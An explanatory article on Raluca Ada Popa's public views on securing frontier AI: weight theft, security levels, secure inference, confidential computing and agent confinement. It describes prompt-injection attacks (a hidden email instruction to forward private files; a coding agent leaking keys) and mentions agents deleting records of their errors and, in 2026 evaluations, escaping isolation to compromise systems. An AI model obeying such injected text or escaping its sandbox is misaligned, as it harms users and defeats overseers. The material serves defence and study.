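# Raluca Ada Popa's public views on securing frontier AI models and systems

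## Popa's role and the record of her views

Raluca Ada Popa is a Romanian computer scientist who works on applied cryptography and computer security. She is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a security researcher at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. At Google DeepMind she has led the artificial general intelligence (AGI) security team. Google (2025) describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". AGI security means protecting very capable AI models, the systems around them and the people attackers could use them against.

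Popa's public record covers the theft of trained models, the design of systems that let people use AI without exposing their data, and the use of AI to attack or repair software. Only a little of it is hers alone, and she signed the rest with colleagues, in one case about thirty of them. Any account of her views therefore has to separate what she said herself from what she signed as part of a group.

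### Career and commercial interests

Popa completed her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 with a thesis titled *Building practical systems that compute on encrypted data*. The thesis addresses a long-standing problem with storing sensitive data on someone else's server. A hospital can encrypt the records it stores there, but the server normally has to decrypt them before searching them, and whoever controls the server can then read everything. In 2011 Popa, Catherine Redfield, Nickolai Zeldovich and Hari Balakrishnan presented CryptDB, a system that answers ordinary database queries over data that stays encrypted. To find every patient with a given diagnosis, the hospital's software sends the diagnosis in encrypted form, and the server returns the rows with the same encrypted value. The server never holds the key, but whoever controls it can still see which rows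 match one another, because the fast search relies on those matches.

After a postdoctoral fellowship at ETH Zurich, Popa joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015, where she helped found and direct two research labs, RISELab and SkyLab. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave her its 2021 Grace Murray Hopper Award for her work on computing over encrypted data. By April 2025 she was also a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to RSAC Conference's *The Cryptographers' Panel*.

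It is unclear whether she still leads the AGI security team in late 2026. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) gave her title as Head of Security & Privacy Research and Gemini Security Lead. She may have been promoted and kept the older post, or she may have left it, and Google has published nothing that settles which. Mikel Rodriguez, who has written with her, says on a personal website that he leads research within DeepMind's "Frontier & AGI Security Group", but this does not establish who heads the group. The latest public evidence of Popa at Google is *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026), an announcement of two new models published on 2 September 2026 under her byline and that of product director Tulsee Doshi. The safest description for December 2026 is that she has led Google DeepMind's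 AGI security team and, based on her July title, heads its security research.

She also has business interests in the field. ACAMS's *Raluca Ada Popa* lists her as co-founder and president of Opaque Systems and as a co-founder of PreVeil, and Ericsson's *Raluca Ada Popa* adds that she was PreVeil's chief technology officer. PreVeil sells encrypted email and file storage. Opaque sells software for confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The ACAMS biography dates from her time as an assistant professor, so it is good evidence that she once held these positions but weak evidence that she still does.

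In May 2024 she became an adviser to Hyperbolic, a company that offers AI computing on machines belonging to many separate owners. In announcing her appointment, Hyperbolic (2024) said that a machine's owner must not have access to the data a customer runs on it, and that it wanted her help using confidential computing to prevent such access. It is unclear whether she still advises the company.

Popa helped found a company that sells confidential computing, so when a text she co-wrote recommends it for AI, readers would want to know about that tie and to see evidence from people with no stake in the technology. The tie does not count against the argument, since she was working on the underlying problem years earlier. Similarly, readers of her posts about Google's security products would want to know that Google employs her.

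### The basic ideas

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A toy spam filter might have two weights. It adds 2 points for every link in an email and half a point for every exclamation mark, and it blocks any message that scores above 6. Someone who copies those numbers has the filter without collecting the thousands of emails the developer used to work them out. They can also change the 2 to a 0, so that links no longer count against a message. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can be copied and altered in the same way, though it has vastly more weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

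Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of an organisation's systems. If an attacker took over one engineer's account and sent those 200 gigabytes out over thirty days, the average rate would be about 77 kilobytes a second, less than a typical video call uses. A defender who watches only for sudden large transfers would miss the theft.

Whether a defence is good enough depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. For example, encrypting the disk that holds a model's weights protects them from a burglar who steals the disk, but not from an employee whose account can use the decryption key. Two people who disagree about whether a laboratory is "secure" may really be disagreeing about which of these attackers it should expect.

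Least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires, is one way to limit the harm a dishonest or hacked employee can do. An engineer who measures how quickly a model answers has to send it questions but does not need to open the file that holds the weights. Someone who steals the engineer's password could then send the model questions too, but could not copy the weights.

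Much of the writing that Popa has signed relies on a distinction between misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately gets an AI system to do, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. PM Global's *Google DeepMinds Responsible Path to AGI* (2025), a summary of the thirty-author paper, separates them by who the adversary is: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment. For example, a user misuses a coding assistant by getting it to write a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom. If a user asks the assistant to tidy a server and it deletes the record of its own errors, knowing that its developer would object, that is misalignment. Deleting the record by accident would be a mistake, which the paper treats as a separate kind of risk.

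Misuse and misalignment call for different defences. Against misuse, PM Global's summary lists access control, safety measures in the model, monitoring and early warning of dangerous capabilities. A developer can check who its customers are and cut off those who do harm. These checks do little against misalignment, which can occur even when the customer is honest. For that problem, the summary describes a first layer of training and oversight of the model, and a second layer of safeguards in the surrounding system in case the first fails.

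Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly under either heading. It targets AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf. In the usual example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling it to forward the user's private files to a stranger. The agent receives the request and the hidden line as the same kind of text, so it may obey both. The user is the victim, and the agent has no aim of its own that conflicts with the developer's. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends several layers of protection: training the model to resist such instructions, checking inputs and outputs, and placing guardrails in the system around the model. Least privilege is one of these guardrails. An agent that can read the inbox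 but cannot send mail may still write a misleading summary, but it cannot forward the files.

### The record and how far it can be attributed

Popa's own words carry the most weight as evidence of what she thinks, and there are few of them.

- May 2024: Hyperbolic's announcement included a short written statement from her, which ends on the hope of making private decentralised AI normal.
- April 2025: she spoke on the Cryptographers' Panel at RSAC Conference, a large annual meeting of the computer-security industry, alongside Whitfield Diffie, Ed Felten, Adi Shamir and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.
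- 29 May 2026: the programme of the ACM's CAIS conference listed a half-hour talk under her name alone, Popa (2026), in *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse*.

"Popa said" and "Popa argues" are appropriate only for items like these, and even these have limits. Her statement for Hyperbolic is promotional, and when she wrote "Our long-term goal is to set a new standard in AI privacy", "our" included the company. RSAC Conference announced that its panel would discuss what security will mean in a world that depends on AI, along with quantum computing and cryptocurrencies, but those were the organisers' questions, and only her answers would be evidence of her views. The organisers of the May 2026 talk listed it under operational experience and published the title without an abstract. The listing shows that she was to speak about Google's work to stop people from using Gemini for cyberattacks,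 but not what she recommends. No recording of the talk has surfaced, nor has any podcast or interview from 2024 to 2026, in English or Romanian, in which she sets out her views on securing frontier models.

Texts with a handful of authors make up the larger part of the record.

- March 2025: *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which she wrote with Rodriguez, Four Flynn and others at Google DeepMind, and which Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* presents as a method for testing whether language models could help to develop cyberattacks.
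- April 2025: a Google DeepMind blog post by Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa explained the same framework to a general audience.
- October 2025: Popa and Flynn introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws in software.
- 21 July 2026: Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, presented a small model for finding such flaws and explained why Google would at first offer it only to governments and trusted partners.
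- 2 September 2026: Doshi and Popa announced its successor, together with a general-purpose model.

Someone who signs a text with one or two others has presumably read all of it and is willing to defend it in public. It is therefore fair to write that "Popa and Flynn argue" something, and to hold her to it later, although who drafted which sentence is unknown. The product posts are also company announcements, so when Popa and Flynn write that "we have taken an intentional approach" to releasing the model, "we" means Google. The sentence is evidence of a company policy that she publicly defends, but it cannot show whether she would have chosen that policy herself or argued inside the company for a stricter or looser one.

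Press coverage tends to blur the source of statements attributed to Popa. Help Net Security reported that Popa and Flynn "said" the July model had found serious flaws in Google's own systems within two hours, which reads like an interview remark. The finding appears in their joint post, where they credit it to Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team. The article also attributes CyberGym, a public benchmark, to Google's Big Sleep team, but the post describes Big Sleep's evaluation as a separate test that went beyond CyberGym. When a news report differs from the joint text it describes, the joint text is better evidence.

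The remaining item is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025 that covers both the theft and the misuse of models. It has thirty authors and lists Popa as a core contributor. That is good evidence that she did substantial work on the paper and accepted its general direction, but not of her opinion on any particular sentence, since a paper of that size usually combines parts written by different people.

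According to Fortune (2025), the paper criticizes Anthropic for putting comparatively little weight on rigorous training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for concentrating too much on alignment research. Both companies compete directly with Google. The evidence supports attributing these criticisms only to the paper. It does not show that Popa considers Anthropic's security weak, and there is no statement of her own to that effect.

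Publications signed by a Google team as a whole, without her name, are even weaker evidence of her views. One example is Google DeepMind's advice on prompt injection. It comes from her employer and concerns her field, and she may well agree with it, but it is only background to an account of her views.

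## Protecting model weights as part of AGI safety

The fullest argument for protecting model weights published under Popa's name is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that lists her among its thirty authors. No version of the argument in her own words has been found.

The paper's strategy against misuse is to keep people who intend serious harm from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software would help both the grid's engineers and a saboteur, and the developer wants to help only the engineers. The strategy uses two kinds of barrier. Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask and restricting access to vetted customers. Security mitigations are safeguards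 against theft of the weights.

Deployment mitigations depend on security because most of them fail once someone else has the weights. Monitoring and customer checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a copy that runs elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it by training the model further (fine-tuning) on a small set of examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse. Shah and colleagues cite research that found refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, which helps explain why so little extra training undoes it.

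Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model could in principle limit misuse even after a theft, because the thief would have to teach the model that knowledge again. The paper sets a demanding standard, under which restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. It reports that researchers dispute whether any current method truly removes knowledge. A method that did so would make weight security much less important for preventing misuse.

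### When a model needs protection

Strong security is expensive and can slow research and hinder beneficial uses, so the paper recommends against applying the strictest measures to every model. It proposes that developers first run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model has capabilities that would make severe harm possible. A model without those capabilities needs no special protection, because a thief would gain little from it. The evaluations should use a version of the model without refusal training, since that is effectively what a thief would have.

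A laboratory cannot rebuild its data centres in the week after a model passes a dangerous threshold. The paper therefore proposes forecasting when models will reach the threshold and leaving a safety margin, so that the work starts early.

Theft is also permanent, and people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. In one cited case, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with techniques that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. After a discovery like that, a developer can add safeguards to the model on its own servers, but not to a copy stolen a year earlier. A model that looks harmless today may therefore deserve more protection than its test results suggest.

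### The security measures

Shah and colleagues would protect everything from the training data to the model's architecture, but they expect attackers to target the finished model's weights first. They begin with access control, applying least privilege to buildings as well as software and withdrawing access once the work is done. Staff should prove who they are with more than a password, such as a physical security key, and a dedicated team should monitor how people use their access. If an account that has only ever run tests starts reading weight files, an attacker may have tricked its owner into revealing the password.

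The next step is to harden the systems around the model. The developer logs activity, looks for signs of exfiltration and finds weights that staff have stored in the wrong place, since guarding one copy does little good if another is on someone's laptop. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, but expected the practice to decline. Other software should reach the model only through a narrow interface. That interface also needs limits on use, because attackers can recover some information about the weights by sending many ordinary queries.

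The paper adds encrypted processing because insiders and skilled intruders can get past the earlier defences. Confidential computing would keep the weights unreadable even to someone who has broken into the server. The paper describes this as easier to do when a model is answering users than during training, because training requires larger changes to the infrastructure and engineers need to look inside the process to fix errors.

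Popa has a commercial tie to confidential computing, but RAND, an American policy research organisation with no evident stake in it, also recommends the technology. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which it interviewed 32 experts, includes confidential computing, "when available", among its measures against state-sponsored attackers. This support is independent, but it is expert judgement and not a test. Shah and colleagues also do not measure how much any of their security measures would reduce the risk of theft.

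### An example of a restricted interface

The paper singles out reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own as a goal particularly relevant to AI. This is difficult because many researchers work with the weights every day. The paper proposes building interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work, and then hardening those interfaces. RAND makes a similar recommendation and points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights.

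Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 people at a laboratory can copy the weights, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account to an attacker. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is about 33%. Careful hiring can only partly reduce the risk, because one dishonest person or compromised account is enough for the weights to be stolen.

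The laboratory then moves the weights to a separate system. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model submits training examples and settings, and the system runs the job. The researcher gets back scores and a way to query the new version, but the weights never leave the system. Five administrators can access them, and two of the five must approve any copy.

An attacker who takes over a researcher's account now has to break through the interface as well. If that works one time in fifty, the annual risk through the 400 accounts falls from 33% to about 0.8%. The risk that two of the five administrators fail in the same year is about 1 in 100,000 if their failures are independent. One well-made phishing campaign could fool both, but the interface is still likely to be the weaker point, which is why the authors want developers to harden it. If researchers can run any code they like next to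 the weights, that code could read the file and send it out in pieces, and the laboratory would lose most of the protection the interface added.

Limits on output make this harder. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends hardware that caps how much data can leave the system storing the weights. At 5 kilobytes a second, the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 15 months to copy. A cap this low would suit a research or storage system but not a public service, which has to send out much more data to answer thousands of customers at once.

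The interface can also slow researchers down. If it does not support an unusual experiment, the researcher may have to wait for a colleague to add the function. If this happens often, staff will press for exceptions, and each exception is another way to reach the weights.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels for each kind of risk and recommends a security level for each capability level. At these capability levels, a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. The framework is company policy, not a statement by Popa. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, appears to be the latest.

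RAND defined the original five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. Google DeepMind added another, Security Level 2+.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Only as the basis for SL2+ |
| SL2+ | As SL2, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | Models that greatly help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |
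| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not its detailed lists of measures, so a model at Google DeepMind's SL3 need not have every protection on RAND's list. Its SL2+ is meant to protect against much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but with fewer measures. Its examples for SL2+ include background checks, teams that look for insider threats and exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers. It considers hardened interfaces important for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. However, measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone,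 which Shah and colleagues emphasise, first appear in its examples for SL3. Under these recommendations, a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks could meet the minimum without them. The company says that its security may often exceed these minimums.

Google DeepMind stops at SL2+ for chemical and biological weapons because it believes the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This seems too optimistic, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them. RAND points to one clear case in which a leading model has already leaked and a second that arguably qualifies.

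The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level of security if the company judges it adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes SL2+ as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### Whether a laboratory can stop a determined state

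A sceptic could object that these measures are futile against a determined state, and there is good evidence for this view. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins, and notes that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an attack that would be very expensive for a criminal group may cost a state very little extra. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

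One reply is that most attacks are not of this kind. RAND distinguishes the standard operations of leading cyber powers, which they can carry out more than a hundred times a year, from their top-priority operations, which are rare even for the most advanced states. A laboratory that can stop criminals, dishonest employees and routine state espionage is protected against most of the people who might steal its model, even if a state's best effort would still succeed.

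This is a good reason to invest in SL3 and SL4, but it does not show that they are enough for the most dangerous models. Google DeepMind warns that a model able to automate AI research could let whoever holds it quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, which "could be catastrophic". Such a model would clearly be a top-priority target, but the company recommends SL4 for it, which by RAND's definition is not enough to stop a top-priority operation.

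Some researchers think laboratories could close this gap with government help. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Washington think tank IFP. A 2026 draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Neither plan shows that a working AI company can operate this way.

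A state could also steal the ideas behind a model and train its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Weight security would at least force the state to pay for its own training run, which takes time and many chips.

No public statement by Popa on whether a laboratory can keep a determined state out has surfaced.

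### Whether theft matters when open-weight models are close behind

The other objection is that attackers may not need to steal weights. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and users can fine-tune away the safeguards just as a thief would. In 2025 Four Flynn, also one of the thirty authors, remarked that serious attackers would probably use open or custom models, though this does not show that Popa agrees.

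How much a thief gains by stealing a closed model's weights depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

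Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private figure may be closer to the real difference.

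If the lag is only three or four months, an ordinary criminal has little reason to attack a well-defended laboratory, because waiting takes less effort and carries no risk of arrest. The objection is strong for models that are only slightly better than what anyone can download, and Google DeepMind largely accepts it. The company says that stronger security brings limited benefit when similar public models have weaker protection, and that its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

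The objection is weaker for the most important models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A thief inside the network could take an unreleased model, and the head start would be longer than comparisons of public models suggest. Average scores are also a poor measure of a specific danger, since an open model can be close on general tests and far behind at designing a pathogen. A few months can also be valuable to defenders, who could use the time to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. If a model can automate AI research, even a short head start could be decisive.

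The lag also depends on security. If someone stole and published the best closed model tomorrow, the lag behind that model would fall to zero. A short lag today is a reason to expect less from weight security, but it does not show that laboratories could drop it without consequences.

Popa does not appear to have addressed the open-weight objection in public. The closest evidence is her July 2026 post with Flynn, in which they defended initially offering a small model for finding security flaws only to governments and trusted partners. Limiting access makes most sense if outsiders cannot easily get something equally good elsewhere, but the post does not specify how much better she thinks the model is than those alternatives.

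## Cryptography and system design for AI deployments and agents

When a hospital uses a company's AI model to analyse a scan, usually either the hospital sends the scan to the company, which can then see it, or the company installs the model at the hospital, which then has the weights. At Berkeley, Popa worked on ways to keep both the scan and the weights private. Her two main papers on this, from 2020 and 2021, are best read as a record of her earlier work. They deal with small image-recognition networks, and no statement has been found in which she recommends the same methods for today's frontier models.

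### Secure inference

Secure inference means running a model so that its owner does not see the user's input and the user does not see the weights. Ordinary encryption protects the user's input only until the model owner's server decrypts it. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl et al., 2020) presents a system in which the server never decrypts the input. Popa is the last of the paper's five authors.

The basic method splits numbers between the client and the server. Suppose a model has a single weight, 3, which only the server knows, and the client's private input is 5. The model should return 3 × 5 = 15.

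1. Before it has any input, the client picks a random number, 2, as a mask. It encrypts the mask with its own key and sends it to the server.
2. The server picks a mask of its own, 4. The encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, so the server can multiply the hidden 2 by its weight and subtract 4 without learning the client's mask. It returns the result, and the client decrypts it: 3 × 2 − 4 = 2.
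3. Once the client has its input, it subtracts its mask and sends 5 − 2 = 3. The server computes 3 × (5 − 2) + 4 = 13.

The client now holds 2 and the server holds 13, which add up to 15. This works for any numbers because both masks cancel out. The server has seen the input only with an unknown number subtracted, and the client has seen a multiple of the weight only with another unknown number subtracted. The real system draws its masks at random from a very large range, so the masked numbers reveal nothing.

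A client that learned the total of 15 could divide by 5 to find the weight. But in a network with many layers, each layer's result stays split between the two sides as it goes into the next layer, and the client learns only the final prediction.

Multiplication and addition are easy when each number is split between the two sides, but other steps in a neural network, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are slow. Delphi swaps some of these slow steps for simpler arithmetic, which makes the network faster but can make it less accurate. A planning program looks for a good balance between speed and accuracy. Delphi also does much of the computationally heavy cryptography before the input arrives. Mishra and colleagues report that it returned predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

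That is a large improvement on a very slow starting point. One of the networks they tested, ResNet-32, has roughly half a million weights, so a model with 100 billion is about 200,000 times larger. Researchers have since extended secure inference to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but are still trying to make it more efficient. *SecDTD* (2026), which cites Delphi, proposes dropping some tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) partway through the computation. No leading developer is known to serve a frontier model through cryptographic secure inference.

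### Clients that break the rules

Delphi's guarantee holds only if both sides follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Assuming that both sides will follow it is reasonable for two hospitals with a contract, but not for a public service with thousands of anonymous customers.

In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and two colleagues, with Popa as last author, found that a client who breaks the protocol's rules could learn the weights from many of the leading secure inference systems, using 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that works from a model's ordinary answers. If that ordinary attack needed a million queries, a dishonest client would need between about 3,200 and 45,000. A technique meant to keep the weights secret would therefore have made them easier to steal, and a developer who relied on limiting each customer's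 queries would have to set the limit far lower.

The system they built to prevent this is also called Muse. Once the input arrives, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a comparable system that trusts the client, and sends 1.4 times as much data. It is still 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier systems that defended against dishonest clients. *SIMC* (2022), by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, presents another defence against the same attack. Neither result makes the technology ready for commercial use. The mc2-project code page for *Muse* carries a warning that the software is an academic prototype that has not had careful review.

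Secure inference protects users' privacy, but it also makes it harder for a frontier developer to apply some of the deployment mitigations in the previous section. If the server cannot read a request, it cannot check whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The developer could run a misuse filter under the same cryptography, but that would require more computation, and staff still could not read a suspicious conversation.

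### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims for a similar result by running the model on the user's data inside the chip's protected memory. Before sending any data, the user's device requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running in that memory. If it is the program the user expects, the device encrypts the data so that only that program can decrypt it.

Running a large model inside protected memory usually slows it by a modest percentage, whereas cryptographic secure inference can multiply the running time many times over. The chip works on unencrypted data inside the protected memory, so most of the extra work comes from encrypting data on the way in and out. A developer can also put a misuse filter inside the protected memory, where it can read requests that the operator cannot.

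Delphi's users rely on mathematics and correct software, but users of confidential computing must also trust the chip's maker and rely on nobody having found a flaw in the chip. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to tamper with the hardware or learn secrets from its power use and timing. A bug in the protected program can also leak data, even if the chip is secure. For a frontier model, confidential computing is the more practical choice today, but it makes attacks harder rather than impossible. Popa has a commercial interest in this technology, as described earlier, and no comparison of the two approaches for frontier models in her own words has surfaced.

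### Encryption that may not last

All these systems use encryption, and encryption that is safe today may not be safe in twenty years. A large enough quantum computer could break several widely used kinds. According to ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two*, Popa described this threat at the Cryptographers' Panel in April 2025 as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which attackers collect encrypted data today and "decrypt them later when quantum computers are ready".

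The panel thought such a machine was probably more than a decade away. Whitfield Diffie said the data might still matter by then because intelligence agencies keep intercepted messages for a very long time. He expected people to be working on today's traffic for the rest of the century. Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommended hybrid encryption, which adds a newer, quantum-resistant layer on top of a conventional one, so that an attacker has to break both.

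Daksha Bhasker, a security specialist in the audience, reported that the panel was divided over how to manage the risk from harvested data, but did not say who took which side. Popa's remark shows that she thought the threat worth explaining, but not how urgently she wanted organisations to act.

Bhasker points to a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca that helps settle the question case by case. An organisation is already late if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time it will take to replace the encryption, is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption. If the replacement takes five years, medical records that must stay private for 30 years are at risk if the break comes within 35 years. Model weights that lose their value after three years are at risk only if it comes within eight. By this reasoning, an AI company should worry more about its users' conversations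 than about its weights.

The panel also discussed attacks on AI models and how cryptography could help defend against them. Bhasker writes that researchers are still developing these defences, and that the panel wanted quick "litmus tests" that the public could use to judge whether an AI app is safe. She credits these views to the panel as a whole, so they cannot be attributed to Popa specifically.

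### Letting agents act and checking afterwards

Encryption can hide a user's email from the company that runs an AI agent, but it cannot stop the agent from sending that email to the wrong person. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Popa is one of its ten authors, nearly all at Berkeley, so the argument is not hers alone.

Patil and colleagues propose letting an AI agent act first and having a person check the result afterwards, instead of the usual practice of having a person approve each action beforehand. They argue that approving actions often means reading code, which people find difficult, and that checking the result is often easier. To reduce the risk, they propose an undo function and "damage confinement", which limits in advance how much harm an action can do. GoEX, an open-source program that sits between the agent and the user's accounts, provides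 both.

Deleting an email can be reversed if the software saves a copy of each message before deleting it. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes a contract. When the user notices that the contract is missing, the software restores it from the copy.

For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can have the language model write a command that reverses the change, and test the change and its reversal on a small mock database. This lets other users keep working, but the model may get the reversal wrong. Or GoEX can hold the change as provisional until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but slows the system down.

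Sending an email is different, because it can't be recalled after a short time. Patil and colleagues therefore fall back on damage confinement and suggest letting the agent read email but not send it. If the agent picks the wrong recipient for a confidential file, the mistake stays in a draft that the user can correct. This is less convenient, because the user still has to press "send".

GoEX applies the same idea to passwords and access keys. It stores them on the user's device and releases only those a task requires, so a request to post a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, does not unlock the user's bank account. The prototype identifies the service a task needs by searching the request for the service's name. This rule is crude, because a request that says "leave my bank alone" also contains the word "bank". Developers can substitute a better rule, and the paper treats finding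 the smallest set of permissions for a task as an open problem.

Checking afterwards also has limits that better software would not remove. Patil and colleagues concede that it suits some work better than others. They write that tasting a cake tells you more than reading the recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditor reached the result. They also note that errors can take time to show up, and that other work may build on them in the meantime. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of corrupted data that triggers actions in other systems, which restoring the original database would not reverse.

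Undo is weakest against a deliberate attack. An agent's mistakes are sometimes reversible, but an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can choose an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending private files to a stranger. Nearly all the protection against such an attacker has to come from damage confinement.

### Securing the system or the model

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, develops the case for confinement much further. Popa is not known to have contributed to it. The paper argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that might be malicious, and that software outside the model should check every action against a fixed policy before it happens.

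Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the policy lets the agent read the user's calendar and contact only one airline's website. The agent then reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the calendar to a different site. Even if the model follows the instruction, the request fails because the policy doesn't allow contact with that site. Unlike GoEX's main proposal, this check comes before the action and doesn't require a person to notice that something went wrong.

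The paper analyses eleven real attacks on AI products and argues that established security principles could have prevented them. In one case, a hidden instruction in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to leak secret keys. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command. This supports the argument for checking every route by which data could leave. However, the analysis is retrospective, and identifying a rule that would have stopped a known attack is easier than writing that rule in advance.

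Writing the rules is the hardest part of the approach. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with each request. A program also cannot reliably enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". A developer could have another model write the policy, but that model can make mistakes too.

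Least privilege also leaves a gap when a task needs both private data and access to the outside world. The position paper proposes information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and restricts where it may go. For example, calendar entries might carry the label "private", and the software would refuse to send them to an unknown website. But a language model mixes everything it reads. If an agent has read a private calendar and an untrusted web page, the software has to assume that every sentence the agent writes afterwards contains information from both. Before long, all of the agent's output carries every label, and the agent can do very little.

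Other researchers put more effort into making the model itself resist hidden instructions. The position paper calls this the dominant view in the field and accepts that such defences can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. Another good argument for them is that outside checks cannot catch harmful actions that the policy allows. A policy that lets an agent email the user's colleagues will probably also allow an email that gives them false sales figures, and only something that understands the task can tell that the user did not want that.

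Attackers can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each failure. A fixed rule against an action blocks it every time, if the software enforces the rule correctly.

That proviso matters more as models improve. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, escaped their isolated environments and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The position paper argues that this failure is not evidence against isolation in general, because the isolation was incomplete. This is a fair point, but one could make it after any escape. Developers need a way to tell before deployment whether the isolation is complete,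 and the paper acknowledges that building and validating such systems is difficult.

Few people propose relying on only one kind of defence. The position paper recommends both robust models and outside checks, and Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published in October 2026, calls for work on the system, the model and the user. People disagree about which defence has to hold when the others fail. The case for an outside check is stronger for actions that would do serious, irreversible harm, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. There is no good substitute for a better model in everyday judgements about what a user meant.

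Popa's co-authored texts tend to favour checks outside the model. Patil and colleagues call language models untrusted and doubt that training alone will remove their errors. The thirty-author paper on AGI safety suggests treating a possibly misaligned model somewhat like an untrusted insider. CodeMender, the repair agent she introduced with Flynn, checks its own work, which is compatible with an emphasis on either outside checks or training.

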